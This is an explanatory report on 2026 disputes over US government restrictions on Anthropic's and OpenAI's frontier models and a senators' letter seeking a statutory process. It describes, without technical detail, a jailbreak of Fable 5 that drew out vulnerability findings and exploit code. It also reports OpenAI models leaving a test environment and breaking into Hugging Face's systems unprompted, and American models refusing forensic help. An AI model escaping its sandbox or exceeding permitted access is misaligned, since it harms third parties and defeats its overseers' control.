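# The August 2026 letter from five Senate Democrats on access to frontier AI models

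## The events of June and July 2026 that led to the letter

On August 3, 2026, five Senate Democrats wrote to six senior Trump administration officials about access to the most advanced artificial intelligence models. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly asked how the government decides that an American company should withhold a model from the public, or from foreigners, and which laws allow it to do so. They also asked for a public process based in statute.

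Two decisions in June led to the letter. A Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. Two weeks later OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, limited the release of its new model to about 20 companies at the administration's request. In July, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during testing, which gave the senators a reason to want some government involvement.

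### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The ones at issue here write text and code in response to typed requests, called prompts, and can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Officials in 2026 were worried about the models' ability to find software flaws, because a model that can find a flaw for an owner who wants to fix it can also find it for someone who wants to break in.

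Developers therefore train their models to refuse some requests and add other safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past those safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. It thinks that probably no model can resist every jailbreak attempt.

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their frontier models on computers that they or their cloud partners control, and customers reach the models over the internet, so the developer can turn a model off. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because it has published the weights, the numerical parameters the model learned in training, and anyone can download them and run the model. The senators were thinking mainly of open-weight models from China, which they feared customers would turn to.

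An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian items and on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Besides publishing rules, BIS can send a single company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a stated kind of transaction, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. An export can also take place within the United States. If a company in Texas releases controlled technology or source code to an Indian engineer in the next office, the law treats the release as an export to India, known as a deemed export.

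### Anthropic's models go on sale and come off again

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company at first thought it too dangerous for general release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organisations that defend software and infrastructure against attack. By early June about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Companies and officials use the term "trusted partners" for organisations that get a model before the public does, or instead of it.

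On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic launched two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it said were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to everyone. Separate AI systems called classifiers screened requests to it, and an older, weaker model answered any they flagged as involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 did not have the cybersecurity safeguards and was available only to the Glasswing partners.

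Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with government officials before the launch and had their approval to release it, an unnamed person close to the company told Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). This is only one side's account. On June 2, a week before the launch, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary government review of some frontier models before release, but agencies had not yet worked out how the review would run.

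On Friday, June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, addressed to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day. Until further notice, Anthropic would need an individual licence before it exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted by Bloomberg (2026). Under export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any company incorporated elsewhere, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

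Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Anthropic complained that he had given no specifics. The company understood from what officials had told it orally that the concern was a jailbreak of Fable 5. It later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The company and the administration disagree about how serious the jailbreak was.

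The June 12 directive left Americans free to use both models and allowed Anthropic to apply for licences to give foreign nationals access. It did not order a worldwide shutdown. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Blocking traffic from abroad would not have been enough, because the directive also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a French student in Boston. Limiting access to the vetted American firms in Project Glasswing would probably not have worked either, since those firms employ foreign nationals too. Anthropic risked penalties for every answer that went to the wrong person, so it disabled both models for all customers that night. Its other models stayed available.

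Fable 5 had been on the market for three days by then, and Anthropic described it as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". In its statement that Friday, the company said it would comply, but it called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new frontier models from reaching the public. It also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and the senators asked for much the same thing seven weeks later.

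### Eighteen days of negotiation

At first the public had little to go on beyond Anthropic's account. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department, but its text became public only on June 16, when Bloomberg printed it. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court to throw out the directive, arguing, among other things, that it exceeded the statute, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

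Anthropic's technical staff held talks with officials almost every day from June 12 on and went to the Commerce Department in person the following Monday. Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, met Lutnick and other senior officials. Amodei stayed in the background, and people familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that this helped reduce friction. He had reason to keep a low profile because Anthropic had been feuding with the Pentagon for months over limits it wanted on military uses of its models, and the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. Officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns.

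The government first eased the restrictions on Friday, June 26, two weeks after the directive, in a second letter from Lutnick. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the passage and adds that the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, for a few government-approved users, while the version Anthropic had built for the general public remained unavailable. This sequence makes sense if officials feared that the wrong people would gain access, since it is easier to vouch for a short list of known defenders of critical infrastructure than for everyone who might use a public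 website.

It was not clear at the time what Anthropic had done to earn this, as Wingrove and Metz noted. Lutnick mentioned only "significant progress" and the company's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases.

On Tuesday, June 30, the government lifted the remaining controls. Lutnick announced on X that the controls in his June 12 letter "are withdrawn" and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" (Fortune, 2026) with US interests.

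In a statement the same day, Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier would also make Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming work. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models, had tried both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong.

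Anthropic also promised to give government partners earlier access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks. It would set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry. It was already doing some of this. The statement does not separate what officials had demanded from what the company had offered, so outsiders cannot tell from it what another developer in the same position would have to do.

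Fable 5 returned to users around the world on Wednesday, July 1. The controls had lasted eighteen days.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating over models it had already launched, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. It had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the White House in early June. OpenAI thought it might have to release the model in stages, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

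The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said the offices wanted only a small set of government-approved partners to have GPT-5.6 at first, because it had "Mythos-like" capability. On June 24, Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The next day, Altman wrote in a memo to employees that officials would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview, The Information reported.

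OpenAI released the model on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, to about 20 companies that it did not name. Its public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), is milder than Altman's memo. It says OpenAI was starting "at their request" with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which is much less than seeking approval. OpenAI executives described an arrangement between the two in WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. They said the company sends the government a list of customers and gets feedback on it, but they could not say how the White House made its choices.

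OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. It called the arrangement a short-term step and wrote that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, roughly matched Anthropic's April model on one test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text. But Sol had not managed to build a complete working attack on the browsers Chromium or Firefox on its own, and OpenAI placed it below the "critical" level of its internal risk scale.

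Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, immediately criticized the arrangement. She complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest model: "No law. No process. No oversight." The Associated Press reported her statement, and WCCB Charlotte ran the report as *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

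The limits lasted thirteen days. CAISI ran more tests, OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, and late on July 7 the company announced that it would release the model to everyone that Thursday. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official objected to the phrase, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing was voluntary. GPT-5.6 went on general release on July 9. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration.

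Both sides can be telling the truth, since OpenAI spoke of a request and the official denied that the law required permission. GPT-5.6 did not need a licence, and neither side has mentioned a threat of penalties. Still, the request came less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had in effect taken a competitor's product off the market, and it is hard to believe that OpenAI felt entirely free to refuse. The public statements do not show how much pressure there was or whether anyone made it explicit.

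### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes both announcements. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safeguards turned down. The models got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's network without being instructed to.

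Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. One of the models was still unreleased. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026). The public had been using GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards on, for twelve days when OpenAI made its announcement.

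## What the five senators argued and asked for

The senators wrote thirteen days after OpenAI announced that its models were behind the break-in. They addressed their letter (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026) to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, White House Chief of Staff Susan Wiles, Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross.

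Most of these names are easy to explain. Lutnick had signed the June 12 directive, and the offices of Kratsios and Cairncross had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Under Executive Order 14409, Bessent's department leads a new clearinghouse that coordinates finding and patching software flaws, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The senators give no reason for including Rubio, though they worry at several points about allied governments and customers.

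It is odder that nobody at the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security received the letter, since the executive order gives all three a role. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", meaning one above a classified threshold of cyber capability. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a part for the Secretary of Homeland Security in protecting federal computer systems and lists the Pentagon's systems among the priorities.

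The senators knew these agencies mattered, because they ask about the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, in their third question. They seem to have written to the people who made the decisions in June rather than the people the order puts in charge of later decisions. As a result, none of the six recipients sets the threshold that much of the senators' first question depends on.

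At least two of the signers hold posts directly relevant to the subject. Gillibrand sits on the Intelligence and Armed Services committees, according to her office's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Warner is vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, the minority party's top post there. The Senate Banking Committee's *Senate Banking Democrats Probe Trump Administration on National Security Impact* (2025) also lists him as a member of that committee, which deals with export controls. Republicans controlled the Senate in August 2026, so none of the five chaired a committee.

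In March 2026, four of the five senators, all but Schiff, and two other Democrats wrote to six AI companies about the Pentagon's use of their models. In the letters, which Senator Warner's office published in *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies' Engagements* (2026), they argued that the "ultimate responsibility" for binding rules lies with Congress.

### The argument

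The senators begin with points on which they agree with the administration. They write that frontier models can help defend networks and speed up science, but can also help hackers and foreign intelligence services, and they cite the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. "The Federal Government cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge", they write, so they accept that officials will sometimes have to restrict a model.

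The senators object to how officials acted in June, saying the Commerce Department used a power it rarely uses, gave no specifics and then negotiated out of public view. Their account leans towards Anthropic's. They call the security concern "undisclosed" and "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding", but don't mention that the administration disagreed about the jailbreak or that Lutnick had cited foreign military intelligence in the directive.

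The senators' argument does not depend on Anthropic being right. They allow that the administration "may have been responding to real security concerns" and write that "even justifiable interventions can create broader harm" if the standards behind them are opaque. Even if the jailbreak was as dangerous as officials feared, a French company that had built a product on Fable 5 still lost the model overnight, and it could not have learned from anything the government had published whether this would happen again, or to which model.

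The senators write that such a company will plan around the uncertainty, and so will others. Developers may delay a launch or move resources away from frontier work. Customers may avoid using American models for tasks where an interruption would do the most harm, and allied governments may doubt that the models will be available when they need them. These harms arise even if the government never restricts another model, because people are responding to the possibility that it will.

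The senators argue that some of the business then goes to China, because Chinese models are cheap and not far behind American ones, and many are easy to get and run. Their evidence that customers are moving is thin. They report that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June 12 directive, but that is evidence about investors, not customers. They also report that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because American models refused to help with the forensic work. The developers' own safeguards caused those refusals. The senators suggest that American labs may be "overcorrecting" out of fear of the government but give no example, though Anthropic's stricter new classifier for Fable 5 might have been one.

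If customers move, more of them will depend on systems that may expose them to censorship, espionage and theft of intellectual property. A restriction meant to protect national security could therefore weaken it. Even someone who cares only about security, and not about Anthropic's revenue, has a reason to want customers to be able to predict what the government will do.

The senators conclude that Congress should write the rules. They ask the administration to help develop a framework that is "public, durable, and technically grounded" and that lets the government act quickly when a risk is real. Durability is the best reason for a statute, because any president can revoke an executive order and a company may be choosing software for the next five or ten years. The senators' other reason is that Congress delegated the export control power to the executive branch, which they think should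 keep Congress "fully apprised" of how it uses that power.

This last step is the weakest, because how predictable the rules are depends on their content as much as on who wrote them. The administration could have given customers much of what the senators wanted without a new law by publishing its review framework in August. A statute that let the Commerce Secretary immediately suspend any model in an emergency would be public and durable, but the French company could predict its access little better than it could in June. The senators do not say which agency should decide, whether developers should have to submit to review, or how dangerous a model must be before the government may step in.

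CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* sums up the letter as a complaint that the administration has been sometimes too passive and sometimes too heavy-handed. The charge of heavy-handedness is clear in the letter, but the charge of passivity is mostly implied by the warning that the government "cannot be passive".

The two charges are consistent if the underlying fault is the lack of a procedure. Without one, the government can overlook a dangerous model and then restrict a safe one on weak evidence. But the break-in doesn't fit well in a letter about access to models, because it happened during OpenAI's own testing and no limit on customers would have prevented it. To stop something like it, the government would have to supervise developers' internal testing, which is a larger power than any it used in June. The senators may have this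 in mind, since their questions include restrictions on "development", but they don't argue for it.

Some of the harshest lines in press coverage of the letter come from the press releases that Gillibrand's and Warner's offices each issued on August 4. In *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*, Gioino (2026) quotes the senators as writing that "without consistent policy governing American models" consumers and businesses would have an incentive to move to foreign vendors, but that sentence is a paraphrase from the releases. In the letter, which is reprinted in full in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Senator Warner's office, 2026), the senators write more cautiously that companies and governments "may hedge" by adopting Chinese or other foreign models. Gioino also attributes to the letter Gillibrand's remark that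 current policy "is a disaster", which she made only in her release.

### The nine questions

The senators asked the administration to explain its "current policy and approach" to limiting access. Their questions are below, in plainer words and with the letter's numbering.

1. How does the government decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and by what standards? A full answer would disclose much of the review framework that the administration had just finished. It would also settle whether a review that the executive order calls voluntary can end in a restriction, as the senators seem to assume.

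2. Which laws does the administration intend to rely on, and will it use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States? Officials would have to set out their legal theory and say whether the June 12 directive was an exception or a precedent.

3. Who decides? The senators list seven bodies, from the Commerce Department to the National Security Council, and ask what each one does. An answer would tell a developer whose approval counts. OpenAI, which dealt with two White House offices and the Commerce Secretary in June, could have used that information.

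4. Can independent experts take part in testing the models, and under what legal authority? The reply would show whether anyone besides the government and the developer checks the results. In June the public learned what government researchers thought of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic.

5. What can a company do if it disagrees? The senators ask about notice, the chance to submit technical evidence, protection of business secrets, deadlines, emergencies and appeals. If officials described what happened in June, the answer might be short: Anthropic received an order that took effect at once, and then it negotiated.

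6. What leads the government to impose, ease or lift a restriction? The senators want officials to distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a flaw that the developer can repair, and both from a capability that is simply too dangerous. They also want developers with comparable models to get comparable treatment. A specific answer would explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request.

7. On what authority do officials tell a developer to change a model, and what record do they keep? The senators include informal demands, and demands that come with a threat of export controls. The administration would have to reveal whether the changes that Anthropic and OpenAI made before their models went on general release were the companies' ideas or the government's. This is probably the most searching of the nine, because pressure of this kind can leave no public trace.

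8. How will the government avoid cutting off people who pose no danger? The senators mean American customers, users in allied countries, operators of critical infrastructure and foreign employees whom officials have found to be no risk. The answer would amount to a plan for exemptions. Lutnick's letter of June 26, with its list of approved organisations, was a first attempt at one.

9. Does the administration think its own actions could push customers towards Chinese models, and what will it do to prevent that? Officials would have to disclose whether they had studied the risk, and a "yes" would concede a large part of the senators' argument.

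Most of these questions are about future policy, and none is about what evidence the government had against Fable 5. Officials could therefore answer nearly all of them in general terms without explaining the June 12 directive.

Four members of the House, two from each party, had sent Lutnick twelve more pointed questions on June 18, when both Anthropic models were still offline. They gave him eight days to answer the questions, which Representative Liccardo's office (2026) published. They asked for the factual basis for his finding about military intelligence and the technical tests behind it. They also asked when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, whether officials had asked the company to fix the problem voluntarily, and whether models that stayed on the market, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. These questions are harder to answer with generalities,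 but they concern a single order. The senators' questions also cover OpenAI's case, in which there was no order for a lawyer to examine.

In questions 5 and 7, the senators ask how officials record their demands in keeping with the Freedom of Information Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, among other laws. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section on export controls, however, keeps licence applications and decisions from the public unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. The next section exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to give notice of new rules and take comments, and allows people to challenge an agency's actions in court. For an order like the June 12 directive, the administration could reply that the law does not require much of the procedure the senators ask about.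 That argument would be harder to make about OpenAI, because the administration did not use the export control statute there.

The senators asked for an answer within 30 days of the officials receiving the letter, which meant early September. They wanted it unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. Companies and their customers could read an unclassified answer and plan around it, but the senators could not publish anything from the annex. The NSA's threshold would presumably have to go in the annex. The officials could name the agency that decides and explain how to appeal in the unclassified part without helping anyone attack a computer system.

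### What such a letter can compel

The officials had no legal duty to reply. *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight* (2017), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the executive branch's view that only the House, the Senate, and the committees and chairmen to whom they have delegated the power can conduct oversight of the executive branch. Other members, including a committee's ranking minority member (its senior member from the minority party), can request information, but an agency "may respond at its discretion".

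A request from a committee or its chairman carries more weight. According to the same opinion, the executive branch must look for a way to accommodate it. The committee can also issue a subpoena, a binding order to hand over documents or testify, and anyone who defies it risks contempt of Congress proceedings. By this standard, the five senators were in little better position in August 2026 than any citizen who asks an agency for its records.

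The opinion was contentious from the start. Its best-known critic was Chuck Grassley, the Republican who then chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee. He wrote to President Trump that it "completely misses the mark" and called its treatment of requests from ordinary members "nonsense". He then held up the president's nominee to lead the office that had issued it. Rapallo (2026), in *How the Senate Should Use the AG Nomination to Reclaim Congress's Authority*, recounts how the White House gave way. Its director of legislative affairs wrote that the opinion was not a statement of the administration's policy, and promised "best efforts" to answer individual members. Two years later the Justice Department (2019) kept the distinction between committees and individual members, but told agencies that they could give individual members' requests "due weight and sympathetic consideration".

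Rapallo, a former Democratic staff director in the House who now teaches law at Georgetown, thinks the opinion was wrong about chairmen as well. He argues that no letter, whoever signs it, is enforceable until a committee issues a subpoena, and that any committee member can propose one. The proposal needs a majority but not the chairman's support. Representative Summer Lee, a Democrat, won a vote to subpoena the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein although the Republican chairman opposed it. Rapallo and the 2017 opinion differ on how much respect a senator's letter deserves, but under either view the administration could leave the five senators' letter unanswered without breaking the law.

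One minority senator did have a stronger power to obtain information on part of the subject. On July 17, Elizabeth Warren, the ranking member of the Banking Committee, asked the head of BIS for documents about export controls on advanced chips and gave him three weeks. Her letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) cites 50 U.S.C. 4820(h)(2)(B)(i), which requires the government to make any information obtained under the export control statute or regulations available to a committee "of appropriate jurisdiction" if the chairman or ranking minority member asks. The committee's Democrats announced the request on July 23 (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026). The request included "is informed" letters to chip companies, but nothing about AI models.

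Warren could probably use the same provision to ask for the Anthropic file. The provision clearly covers whatever Anthropic submitted to BIS under the export rules. It is less clear whether it covers a letter that the government's own officials wrote, such as the June 12 directive, because the government may not have "obtained" it. Warren evidently thinks the government did, and it helps her that Congress, in nearby wording, counts licences and licensing decisions as information "submitted or obtained".

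The five senators did not cite the provision. Warner might have tried to use it as vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, if that committee has the appropriate jurisdiction, but asking Warren to sign would have been safer. Even then, the public might have learned little, because a committee may not disclose what a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee finds that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The provision would have produced information about OpenAI's dealings with the White House only if BIS had obtained that information under the export rules.

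### No public reply

The offices that received the letter did not immediately respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. On August 4, the day after the senators wrote, officials told a handful of technology firms that they would not publish the review framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). That decision, though not a response to the letter, made a full public answer to question 1 unlikely.

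The framework was still unpublished two months later. On October 6, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators had written to administration officials to ask how much the industry had influenced it.

Web and news searches on December 6, 2026, about three months after the deadline, turned up no public reply to the August letter. The officials may have replied to or briefed the senators privately, and a classified answer would not have become public.

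The senators will have more leverage from January 2027, when Democrats will chair the Senate's committees. The party won control of the chamber in November, according to CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026). Some chairmen can issue subpoenas on their own, and the others need a committee vote, which a Democratic majority could win. If a chairman with authority over the subject sends the nine questions again, the administration will have to try to accommodate the request even under the 2017 opinion.

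## The administration's case for acting as it did

Officials gave their reasons for the June 12 directive in Lutnick's letter, posts on X, mostly anonymous remarks to reporters, and July testimony to Congress, but never in a single public document. Together these make a stronger case than the senators' letter suggests. Officials learned that someone had got past safeguards Anthropic had called strong. They asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used their legal powers when it did neither.

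### Amazon's warning and Anthropic's refusal

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration and is its former AI and cryptocurrency "czar", gave the fullest account of its case on X that weekend. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner of both Anthropic and the USG" (the US government) had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". He wrote that Amodei refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the administration reluctantly imposed the controls on a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

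The partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Accounts differ on how its warning reached the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. But *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. If so, officials were already looking for weaknesses in Fable 5 two days after its launch.

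Amazon's warning is harder to dismiss because the company had a large financial interest in Anthropic's success. At least five other companies also called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios did not name them, and some may have been Anthropic's competitors.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without details and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The directive arrived almost three hours after that deadline. In between, Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow, but officials were unmoved because they felt they had "proof", according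 to a summary of Politico's reporting by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

According to both accounts, Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked. Ninety minutes was too short to train new safeguards, so the only real choice was whether to switch the model off. But Anthropic's complaint about missing details is weaker than it first appears, because Amazon had promptly told the company about the jailbreak, and Amodei could hardly have argued that the jailbreak was narrow without knowing roughly what it was.

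Several officials seem to have objected to this reaction as much as to the jailbreak. A senior official said the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said that if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access, "this would have never happened". On this view, a company that will not pause for a few days to check a warning from its own investor gives officials reason to doubt its other assurances.

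### What officials feared

According to Reuters, Lutnick warned in his letter that the models could be diverted to foreign military intelligence. A jailbreak found by researchers in the United States is relevant to that concern because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic itself writes that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards keep Fable 5 users from accessing those abilities.

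Anthropic also conceded on June 12 that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official could therefore accept that Amazon's finding was minor and still worry. If a few researchers could get past part of the safeguards within two days, a foreign intelligence service with more people and time might get much further. The White House feared disruptive, potentially large-scale cyberattacks, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026).

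An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market surpassed Mythos's level, which explains why officials singled out Anthropic. The official said any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration first, so that the government could make sure its defences were ready.

Some of the distrust predated Fable 5. Several weeks before the launch, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that would get Mythos, and officials approved it. The company later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan recount. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security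 Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, Amazon's report gave officials an opportunity to take a step some of them already wanted, and Lutnick's language about diversion fits the dispute over the partner list at least as well as it fits the jailbreak.

More seriously, Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), it was unclear what evidence officials had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its talks with the company, which bars people in China from using its products. Such a discovery would have justified much of what the administration did, so it is odd that officials would not mention it to the one company that could have searched its records for the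 intruders.

### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the directive at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, asked him about reports that Jassy had raised concerns before Lutnick sent the letter. Kessler would not confirm or deny them. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. He told her the decision rested on the government's own view of how risky it was to let the model spread.

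Jayapal pressed Kessler on whether BIS had done its own analysis, and he said that was the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit. He added that the government "makes its own independent assessments of the risks of frontier models". He did not describe the assessment of Fable 5 or say when CAISI had made it. Only about a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the directive, which is little time to evaluate a new jailbreak. Kessler may have meant earlier work on what the model could do, since the government had tested Fable 5 before its launch.

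Kessler also confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. This lets officials act quickly. It also meant that no other department had to agree that the evidence was good enough.

Ami Bera, a California Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation and asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that any company tempted to ignore the path in Executive Order 14409 now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models. Earlier that month, a White House official had said that the timing of a release was entirely up to the company. The two statements are compatible only in that a company may decide when to release a model and BIS may then restrict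 it. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports a similar view from a senior Pentagon official in October.

Kessler's remark suggests an answer to the complaint that the administration treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently. Officials asked both companies to hold back a powerful model. OpenAI agreed, while Anthropic refused and received an order. That explanation is internally consistent, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's conduct before the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the June 9 release date several times and that nobody objected. The path Kessler described barely existed then, a week after the executive order.

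Members of both parties were uneasy about this approach. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler's agency was asking to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, and Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he also expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models.

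### The argument for deciding case by case

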